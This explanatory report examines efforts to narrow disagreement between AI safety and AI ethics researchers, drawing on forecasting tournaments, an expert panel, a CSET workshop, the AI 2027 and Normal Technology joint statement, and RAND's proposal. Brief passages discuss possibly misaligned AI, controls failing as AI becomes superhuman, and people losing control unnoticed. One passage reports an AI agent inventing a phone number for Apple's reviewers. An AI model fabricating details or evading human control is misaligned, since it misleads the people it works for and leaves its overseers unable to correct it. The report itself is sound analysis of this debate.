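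Both sides would also need to trust the judges. The 2023 question about US policy is a good model because its rules called for a panel with equal numbers of forecasters recommended by each group. Participants should state their forecasts for both possible answers, and organisers should distinguish a marginal "yes" from a dramatic one.

Finally, the list should show how each group reasons. *Conditional Forecasting As Model Parameterization* suggests taking another person's breakdown of a problem and filling in one's own probabilities. A safety researcher and an ethics researcher could use this method to find the step they disagree on. The safety researcher would fill in probabilities for the ethics researcher's account of how a harmful system gets approved, and the ethics researcher would do the same for an account of how people lose control of AI.

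*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a policy brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends judging the strength of the evidence for a risk separately from the strength of the evidence against it. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% might have good evidence that AI will remain controllable, or might only lack evidence that it won't. A demonstration of dangerous behaviour might therefore persuade one person who holds that forecast but not another.

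## Forecasts revised as events unfold, without dialogue

Most of the cruxes from the 2023 study have deadlines in 2030, but researchers can already check some older forecasts against what happened. They can also track the forecasts of people who watched AI improve without debating each other. This evidence covers AI experts, superforecasters and the public, none of whom were recruited to represent the safety or ethics camp.

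### How the tournament's short-term forecasts turned out

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored forecasts on 38 short-term questions from the 2022 tournament, in which experts and superforecasters had argued for months. The questions covered AI, climate technology, bioweapons and nuclear weapons. The institute counts 172 questions in total, presumably by treating the parts and dates of the original 59 separately.

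Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows how likely each group had thought the results that AI systems went on to achieve.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
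| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on all four, but they were further off on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Errors like these probably offset the experts' advantage on AI. Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

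Members of the educated public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Yet the typical expert or superforecaster failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and such rules do well on those.

Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. A median works partly because people's mistakes differ and cancel out. If a discussion led everyone to make the same mistake, their forecasts would be closer together, but the median might be less accurate.

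### Why early accuracy does not show who is right about 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute also divided the participants into four groups by short-term accuracy and compared the groups' forecasts of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and forecasts were all close to zero, so people who gave high forecasts of catastrophe had about the same short-term record as those who gave low ones.

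The AI results give only limited support to the experts' higher forecasts of an AI catastrophe. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios for all of them would favour the experts' forecasts by a factor of about 65. But they are far from independent, because the rapid improvement of language models lies behind all of them. The results are also evidence about how fast AI improves, which is only part of the dispute about risk. In the 2023 study, both sides expected very capable AI by 2100 and still disagreed about extinction.

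The absence of a catastrophe so far is even weaker evidence. In 2022 the superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2050 was 0.03%, and the AI experts' was 1.1%. These figures imply a 99.97% and a 98.9% chance of avoiding it. The ratio between those chances is 1.01, so nearly three decades of survival would hardly favour one group's forecast over the other's.

Larger collections of forecasts have the same limitation. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) covers an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they covered periods of hours to years, and those on some highly consequential subjects were systematically biased. Better forecasters may not help much either. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*,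 writes that AI systems now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions, but that researchers still need to learn how their performance declines on other kinds of questions.

The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. The institute will then check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold distinctive views about long-term risk. This will be a better test than the first, although many of the AI questions will again be about progress and its economic effects.

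### A panel that answers the same questions again

Since June 2025 the institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the 339 experts, who come from universities, companies and policy organisations. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote reasons for their forecasts.

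The panel is not designed to persuade anyone, and it has no teams, debates or other organised dialogue. Its members still encounter arguments in the news and in conversations with colleagues. The institute also publishes the main reasons behind high and low forecasts, so panellists can read the other side's case before the next survey.

Disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other 49%. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts as groups, so a dialogue with one person from each profession could easily bring together four people who agree.

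### What changed in nine months

In mid-2025 the institute asked panellists how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade", electricity is at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Each panellist divided their probability among the levels, and their score is the weighted average. Someone who puts 50% on level 7 and 50% on level 8 scores 7.5.

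The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the earlier and later answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both surveys.

| Group | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
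| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17. Both groups came to expect a larger impact, and the superforecasters raised their forecasts more. In the first survey, the largest share of superforecasters thought level 7 most likely. In the second, the largest share chose level 8, as did just over half of the experts.

Over the same nine months, the gap between superforecasters and the public doubled from 0.32 to 0.64, and the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. Events can therefore widen disagreements between groups as well as narrow them, perhaps because some people follow AI more closely than others.

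The evidence that experts and superforecasters moved closer together is also weaker than it looks from the averages. About 15% of participants raised their answers by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by as much. With so much movement in both directions, chance could explain part of the narrowing.

These figures measure expected impact, not risk. A person who expects AI to end most diseases and a person who expects it to end humanity could both choose level 10. The two groups could therefore give the same answers on this scale and still disagree about the risk of catastrophe.

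Forecasts of AI's abilities have converged in a similar way. METR measures how long the software tasks that AI can complete take a human expert. The median superforecaster expected AI to succeed at eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the public 2037. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had been the more doubtful group on all four AI results. The two projects had different participants, so this doesn't show that particular people changed their minds.

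Events also keep overtaking the panel's forecasts. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that 33% meant solving five of 15 problems, so a few lucky or unlucky answers could change the score substantially.

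Forecasts can converge without the forecasters understanding each other any better. In the same survey, panellists with similar forecasts often had very different reasons. Some saw the rush to build data centres as a bubble, while others thought that better AI agents would greatly increase companies' revenue.

### What later surveys asked about risk

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, experts and the public how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports median forecasts of 70% for superforecasters, slightly higher than the 62% for experts, and 35% for the public.

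The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Both figures are below the 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament. That tournament recruited many people who already worked on existential risk, whereas the panel draws on a much wider range of specialists, so the lower figures don't show that experts have become less worried. The institute's summary doesn't include the superforecasters' medians for catastrophe, so readers can't tell from it whether the large 2022 gap between superforecasters and experts has closed.

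Some questions are closer to the concerns of AI ethics researchers. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. The next survey, in June and July 2026, dealt with AI's benefits. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, experts expected rapid progress to raise economic growth much more in rich countries than in developing ones. The paper's summary does not mention a third round of the impact question, so the evidence for the narrowing comes from two measurements.

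### The Millennium Prize question

In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. Each of these seven famous mathematical problems carries a $1 million prize. The median expert put the chance at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (*Wave 2*, 2025). Superforecasters and the public gave largely similar answers.

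Individual experts disagreed much more. A quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Those with high forecasts pointed to AI's Olympiad medals and to Google DeepMind's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Those with low forecasts replied that Olympiad problems can be solved with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Many of them doubted that current language models could produce the new concepts such a proof would need.

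When the institute asked, mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

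The proof came before the earliest of the three dates. This fits the pattern of underestimating AI, although one such surprise would not discredit a 10% forecast. It favours the experts who gave high forecasts over those who thought current methods could not do such work. It doesn't show whether experts or superforecasters are better judges of AI, because the two groups gave similar forecasts. Some people who gave low forecasts have a partial excuse. They relied on the prize's rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award, so they may have been forecasting the award more than the proof.

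The proof also appears to settle one of the 2023 study's cruxes, whether AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem by 2030. Neither group had expected the answer to change its forecast of catastrophe much.

### A question that people could read in three ways

One of the panel's best-known results came from a confusing question. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, the scenario closest to what the heads of AI companies predict. The institute had instead asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of progress. A footnote described a different question, about the probability that panellists would choose "rapid".

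The blogger titotal showed in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that these questions have different answers. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36%. An expert who answered the question correctly would write 36%, which a reader of the original report would take as the expert's probability of rapid progress.

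The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". Ezra Karger, one of the study's leaders, defended the question's design, arguing that people may not agree in 2030 on which scenario came true, but the institute can still count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. He also said that each of the report's main findings rests on several pieces of evidence, and titotal accepted this. However, the correction can't fix the answers of forecasters who misread the question. One superforecaster admitted to misreading it, and others probably did too.

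A commenter on titotal's post separately pointed out that even the "slow" scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher by 2030. If panellists thought that was optimistic, the choice of scenarios may have pulled their answers towards faster progress.

The 2026 survey has a similar question about artificial general intelligence, and the median expert and superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree it exists before 2100. That forecast depends on what respondents believe about the panel as well as the technology. titotal recommends asking people how likely an outcome is and then, separately, what they expect the panel to say. Organisers of a dialogue between the safety and ethics camps would need to do the same, since each camp may distrust the judges as much as it disputes the forecast.

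Good Judgment makes another complaint in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, that the institute's short summary of a survey from early 2026 left out the nuance in the full report. The survey asked when AI would beat superforecasters on a forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because its business is built on superforecasters, but the complaint is a reason to check the institute's headlines against the full reports.

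### Events compared with arguments

In the 2023 study, the gap between the median forecasts of catastrophe narrowed by a fifth over eight weeks of argument. On the panel, the gap on AI's impact halved over nine months without organised argument. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 2023 organisers chose people with extreme views on extinction, while the panel's experts and superforecasters started only about a third of a level apart on a broader question.

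The 2023 study provides better evidence that events influence forecasts. Most of the fall in the concerned group's forecasts came from three people who cited policy or public attention to AI risk as a reason. Even during a dialogue, events outside it seem to have caused much of the change in forecasts.

Events have probably narrowed disagreement most on questions they directly answer. New test scores show how capable AI is, and experts and superforecasters now give similar forecasts of capability. Nobody has shown that the same events brought the two groups closer on whether capable AI will cause a catastrophe, or changed anyone's view of which harms matter most. The predictions that public opponents made in a 2025 joint statement will provide another small test.

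The institute could use the panel to make a proper comparison. It could ask every member to forecast both catastrophe and a present harm, such as automated systems wrongly refusing welfare payments. It could then randomly assign some members to discuss their answers with someone who disagrees, leave the rest to follow the news, and ask everyone again six months later. Both groups would live through the same events, so any extra convergence among those who talked would be due to the dialogue.

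## Workshops and joint statements by public opponents

In July 2025, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a closed workshop on whether AI will take over the work of improving AI. Three attendees with very different expectations of the future looked for predictions about the next few years on which they strongly disagreed, and by their own account found none. Four months later, they and three others wrote a joint statement of what they agreed on. Nobody measured the participants' beliefs before and after either event, but the statement's predictions are specific enough to compare with what happened in 2026.

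### A failed search for near-term disagreement

The three were Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*; Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology*; and Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic. They recalled spending two days on the search and being "quite surprised when the effort failed". They still disagreed "wildly" about the long-term future.

As with the 2023 cruxes, opponents who make the same predictions for the next few years can't expect those years to narrow the percentage-point gap between their long-term forecasts, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes events will settle the argument.

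*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the workshop's own account, describes a day-and-a-half meeting with a wider purpose. Staff of AI companies, officials, academics and people from civil society discussed how AI might automate AI research, how to tell where the process was heading, and what governments could do. Larsen helped write the account, while Kapoor and Carlini attended the workshop but took no part in the writing.

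The participants agreed that leading companies already use their best models, often before release, to build better ones. One successful researcher said that on well-chosen tasks a model could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. The participants also broadly agreed that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI at an ever faster rate, is possible and that preparations should start now. They disagreed about how likely it is and how it ranks against AI's other harms.

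### Four pictures of automated research

People with strong views on how far automation would go tended to fall into two groups. One expected rapid progress to very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. Toner and colleagues found that the two groups easily talked past each other because they pictured the process differently.

In one scenario, AI does a growing share of the research and each gain speeds up the next, until people have almost no part in it. In another, the process gradually stops because the research yields too little to keep the gains compounding.

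A third picture relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about how the slowest parts of a process limit the whole. Suppose AI does 80% of the work ten times faster and the other 20% takes as long as before. The job then takes 28% of the original time (0.20 + 0.08), so research goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, research would go only five times faster. In the last picture, progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

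The participants also disagreed about whether an AI that could do AI research would be good at much else. Some thought it obviously would be, while others expected each new field to require costly data collection, or trial and error that no amount of thinking could replace.

Each side could also explain away evidence against it. When a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expect slow progress see a sign of limited intelligence, while people who expect fast progress blame the software connecting the model to the computer. When AI automates more research tasks, people who expect fast progress see acceleration, while people who expect slow progress reply that those were the easy tasks. Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not resolve the dispute in advance.

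The participants nevertheless wanted better data, and the workshop produced a list of indicators:

| Where to look | What to measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| General abilities | Long tasks, "messy" tasks with vague goals, learning while working | Hard to define precisely |
| Tests of AI research skills | Engineering, running experiments, having ideas, setting strategy | Unlike real working conditions |
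| Inside AI companies | Spending, hiring, the tasks that staff delegate to AI, the gap between internal and public models, the pace of research, researchers' impressions | May come late or reveal trade secrets |

Toner and colleagues marked three indicators as especially feasible and valuable: the length of tasks AI can complete, the pace of AI research, and researchers' impressions. Their account does not record how far any result would change each side's forecasts, whereas the 2023 study did record this for its cruxes. Until both sides commit in writing to how far each result would change their forecasts, either can reinterpret a result after seeing it.

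### How the opponents wrote a joint statement

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* both appeared in April 2025. *AI 2027* describes AI automating AI research and soon far surpassing people. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan compare AI to electricity, which changed the world gradually as people learned to use it.

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) appeared in the magazine Asterisk on 12 November. Carlini brought the authors together after conversations at the workshop and elsewhere, and wrote the first draft. The others rewrote it several times until they were satisfied it represented their views. Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland signed for *AI 2027*, but its other two authors, Scott Alexander and Romeo Dean, did not.

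This way of drafting favours agreement, because the authors could reword or drop anything one of them rejected. The number of agreed points therefore doesn't show how much of the dispute those points cover.

The first five of the eleven points are mainly predictions. They depend on the term "strong AGI", which the authors use for AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them, and faster and more cheaply.

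| Agreed prediction | Reservation from *AI 2027* authors | Reservation from *Normal Technology* authors |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology | It may stop being normal somewhat earlier | None stated |
| 2. Strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal | It will more likely than not arrive in that time | It can't come from the laboratory alone, and a slower route might still fit their view |
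| 3. AI will probably match experts on most existing benchmarks soon | Some benchmarks are important evidence about automated AI research | High scores don't mean that AI can do the job, and people will remain better at many jobs for at least 50 years |
| 4. AI may still fail at simple tasks in 2029, and strong AGI will probably not exist by then | They agree "only barely", and expect a fix for such failures within ten years | A fix will take much longer |
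| 5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Far more powerful AI will follow very quickly | Slow adoption will limit its effects, as with earlier technologies |

On the fourth point, the *AI 2027* side had moved towards its opponents since April. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI went from 2028 to 2030, Larsen's from 2031 to 2033 and Lifland's from 2031 to 2035. They attributed the change to events and improvements in their forecasting model, not to the discussions.

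### What they agreed governments and companies should do

The other six points are mostly about policy. The authors agree that nobody has solved alignment, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not give any system enough power to cause a catastrophe (point 6). AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision-making (7). Developers of the most advanced AI should have to disclose their safety measures, with independent audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers (8). Governments should build the expertise to follow the industry (9). The authors also agree that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good (10) and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous (11).

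Kapoor and Narayanan think other controls can help manage AI even without alignment, while the *AI 2027* team expects those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. The team also thinks it might make sense to hand important decisions to AI one day, after rigorous proof that it is safe.

The agreement on disclosure is substantive because it includes a legal requirement. The larger group at the CSET workshop generally favoured more transparency but disagreed about how much should be mandatory and what companies should tell the public. Still, the joint statement gives no costs or deadlines and names no agency to enforce its proposals.

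It also leaves out the most contentious policy question, whether to slow AI down. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the *AI 2027* authors' organisation, called for delaying superintelligence until 2040 through an international deal that includes a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, as Axios' *First look* reported. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland were among the plan's six authors. Their views on disclosure had also gone further. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model.

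### The predictions after a year

The benchmark prediction has held up well. The authors thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would outscore the best people on every benchmark in three companies' recent technical reports. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues report in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that models had started to saturate most major benchmarks by April 2026.

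Results on two of the tests that the authors named show how fast AI models are improving. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of reasoning puzzles, leading models scored below 1% when it launched in March 2026. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many disciplines, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, as Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

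These scores don't bring the two sides closer, because both expected them and disagree about what high scores mean. Saturated tests also stop being useful indicators. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous abilities in the best models.

The prediction about science was much less accurate. The authors thought that in early 2029 AI would probably still be unable to "independently discover new science". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came more than two years earlier, in November 2026. The same month, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved a decades-old problem about the fastest way to find the network with the lowest total weight that connects a set of points. They wrote that AI had generated the main ideas "with minimal human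 intellectual intervention", as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

The authors could reply that mathematics isn't an experimental science, or that people still chose the problems and checked or simplified the results. They didn't define "independently" or "new science", so their text doesn't settle the point. But on an ordinary reading of those terms, AI has made discoveries that they thought it probably wouldn't make before 2029.

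The two sides probably made the same mistake in this case, although agreement between opponents can look like strong evidence because people with rival theories seem unlikely to share a mistake. The *AI 2027* authors had barely accepted the fourth point, and a text that everyone must sign may end up cautiously worded. Because the authors gave no probabilities for most of their predictions, nobody can tell which side was further off.

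Some of the shared predictions are harder to judge. The authors expected that AI would not be able to work alone for long periods before strong AGI. In January 2026, hundreds of AI agents at the software company Cursor worked for a week without interruption and wrote a web browser of more than a million lines of code, but the browser was far from ready for the public.

The prediction that AI may still struggle with simple tasks has more support. Kapoor and colleagues had an AI agent build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded for about $1,000, but it forgot where the right login details were and invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. But the prediction runs until 2029, and newer models may already be more reliable.

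### Why the authors see no middle position

Many people have tried to take a position between the two essays. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that this is surprisingly hard because each essay rests on its own account of how technology changes society, so combining parts of both may lead to contradictions. They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong.

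The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls the biggest disagreement "paradigmatic". It predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and become capable enough to overcome the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of those obstacles lie outside the technology, in laws, institutions and habits, and that a better-designed AI can't remove them. The speed of self-improvement, a crux for the AI Futures Project, therefore matters little to their argument.

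This also limits what the mathematical results can show. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will affect society slowly even if its abilities grow quickly, and they wrote in advance that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt their view. That is consistent with their theory, but to challenge it, their opponents need evidence about how quickly AI changes workplaces and institutions.

The two sides had at least one disagreement that a test could address. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. The AI Futures Project replied that people had faced no evolutionary pressure to become as good at forecasting as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this missed their point, because they believe human ability depends more on tools and training than on biology. A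 contest could test the prediction without settling that argument. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that by 2026 AI systems equalled or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions, but the prediction also covers teams with tools, so a fair contest would have to include them.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer moderated conversations to written rebuttals, and had taken part in eight to ten over the previous year. They find it easier to understand someone who can answer immediately. The participants talk in private and edit the conversation before publishing it, so they can also ask questions that might make them look stupid. Their experience is useful to organisers, but they enjoy such conversations, and nobody tested whether the format improved understanding.

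### The promised measures

At the end of the statement, its authors said they were working together on measures to show which of the two futures was approaching, and told readers to "stay tuned". They appear to have published no joint measures by early December 2026.

Each side has continued on its own. By October 2026, the AI Futures Project had posted several updates to its forecasts and graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025. One reader commenting on the grading noted that progress on the measurable predictions had run at roughly 65% of the forecast pace.

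Kapoor and Narayanan helped start CRUX, a group of 17 researchers who test AI on long, realistic tasks. Its members include Helen Toner and Steve Newman, who helped organise or write up the CSET workshop. The members differ in what they expect from AI, but none of them wrote *AI 2027*.

CRUX's study of AI research shows why joint work would help. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents six days to investigate questions from two recent research projects and write papers good enough for a leading conference. The agents handled the engineering, although nine of the eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the original researchers rejected both papers. The agents kept making small changes to failing ideas instead of starting again, and spent less than half of their budget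 for using the AI model.

The study's core team disclosed that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence, and that this could have affected the design and interpretation. Their co-authors disagreed about whether the agents had lacked creativity, reasoned badly or become locked into their first idea. The team published the logs and invited adversarial collaborations for later studies.

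*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports a more favourable result from a different test. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, designed experiments for eight open-ended research tasks and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark for research ideas, and this test begins to fill that gap.

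The two studies used different models and measured different things, so both can be right. The CRUX agents had to decide what was worth publishing and manage a project for days, which *TasteVal* didn't require. If the two sides had agreed beforehand on which of these skills matters most for automating AI research, they could have learned more from the results about who was right.

### RAND's search for shared conditions

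RAND, an American policy research organisation, has proposed looking for common ground in a different debate, over AGI strategy. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) want to turn polarised debates into work on concrete strategies. Yuan (2026), introducing the report to Chinese readers, describes a debate between people who insist on rapid progress and people who see AI as a threat to human existence.

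Predd and colleagues argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs both a way of living with it in which people keep meaningful control over their choices and enough stability between rival powers to make that possible. Each depends on the other. Yuan notes that even the United States and China share an interest in avoiding a future in which they can no longer make their own decisions.

Benjamin Boudreaux, one of the report's authors, explained in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that people could lose this control without noticing. AI might make decisions feel easier until it had shaped every option people could choose from.

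The proposal takes no position on how likely extinction is, so people who disagree about that can still support both conditions. That makes it a promising start for a policy discussion. But few people would reject conditions this general, and disagreements will return once someone has to say which decisions people must keep. An ethics researcher might also ask whose control is at stake, since a country can keep its power to decide while one of its welfare offices uses software that leaves the country's poorest citizens with no say.

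RAND is well placed to test the idea because its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders and academics. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants respond to an AI-related crisis, with someone playing the National Security Advisor. RAND could give some groups the two conditions beforehand and see whether they agree on more specific policies than groups without them.

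### How far these opponents represent the two camps

Members of the safety camp wrote *AI 2027*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, they include Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI until he broke with the company in 2024, and Lifland, a superforecaster. But they expect AI to become powerful sooner than many other safety researchers do.

Kapoor and Narayanan only partly represent the ethics camp. They have studied one of its central subjects, the use of software to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Their previous project, AI Snake Oil, dealt with AI's present and near-term effects. But their dispute with the *AI 2027* authors is mainly about how fast AI will change the world and whether people can control it. They also reject the label "AI sceptics".

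None of the joint statement's eleven points is about discrimination, surveillance or the treatment of workers, though the one about government decision-making comes close to the ethics camp's concerns. Many ethics researchers would want to qualify the point that AI's spread is generally good, since some of the systems they study harm people because so many institutions adopted them. The CSET workshop had a similar limit. The people who wrote the account of it include a director of responsible AI practice at Microsoft, but most work on AI policy, security, forecasting or technical research.

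Everyone who signed the statement was willing to write with an opponent. The two sides had already debated each other in public several times, and Narayanan and Kapoor had reported many areas of agreement two months before the statement appeared. The statement therefore shows that friendly opponents can find and publish common ground, but not that the discussions created it. People who refuse to share a platform with the other side would not join such a project, so their objections would be missing from the draft.

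## What adversarial collaboration has achieved in other sciences

The opponents who wrote the 2025 joint statement on AI promised shared measures but appear to have published none. Psychologists, neuroscientists and sociologists have more experience completing joint tests. Their disputes were about topics such as regret, politics and consciousness and did not involve AI safety or AI ethics researchers, but the results are still the best available guide to what happens when both sides of a disagreement design an experiment together and see the result.

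### From a domestic dispute to a protocol

In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman traced his interest in the method to a disagreement with his wife, Anne Treisman, some 40 years earlier, about the role of attention in a visual effect they were studying together. Kahneman designed experiments and got Treisman to agree beforehand that the result he expected would contradict her theory. When the results came out as he expected, she would explain within minutes why they fitted her theory after all. He did the same when she designed a test of his theory and won. He called this ability to explain away unwelcome results the "15 IQ point benefit".

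Kahneman expected even successful adversarial collaborations to change few minds, because theorists can't foresee the excuses they will make for an unwelcome result. Before an experiment, they see no way for their theory to produce that result, so they provisionally accept the test. Afterwards, they can work backwards from the result to a small change in the theory that would explain it, and they do this in good faith.

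He developed a formal protocol while working with two friends, Tom Gilovich and Vicki Medvec. Kahneman had claimed that people kick themselves more over things they did than over things they failed to do. Gilovich and Medvec found that old people spend more time regretting what they hadn't done. Kahneman replied that this kind of regret is wistful and not intense. Their joint experiment showed that it is mostly wistful but can be intense, so nobody had been quite right. (Gary Latham and colleagues had published jointly designed experiments on goal setting in 1988, but Kahneman didn't know about them.)

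Daniel Kahneman's next opponent, Ralph Hertwig, was not a friend, and the two didn't fully trust each other. They chose the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Under the protocol they published afterwards, both sides accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive. Each may then propose another experiment, so any new explanation from the losing side has to be tested too. The arbiter keeps detailed records, because people later argue about exactly what they predicted.

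Projects today typically follow four steps:

1. The two sides write down their rival claims and the results they expect.
2. They agree on what would count against each claim and preregister the plan, which means posting it publicly before they collect data.
3. They run the test together, or leave the data collection or analysis to someone neutral.
4. They publish whatever comes out, sometimes with a separate interpretation from each side.

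Diehl, Revers and colleagues (2025), in *Students' motives for restricting academic freedom*, followed these steps in a politically heated dispute. Two researchers, the "proponents", thought students who want to cancel campus talks mainly object to conservative views. Two critics thought students care more about academic standards and possible harm. A fifth researcher acted as referee. The team asked 1,003 university students in Germany about fictional talks and varied the details at random.

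| Feature of the talk | Proponents' prediction | Critics' prediction | Change in support for cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative view, not progressive | More support | No difference | +31 percentage points |
| Journalist's opinion, not professor's research | No difference | More support | +7 points |
| Includes a policy recommendation | No difference | More support | +7 points |
| Campus groups have criticised it | No difference | More support | No clear change |

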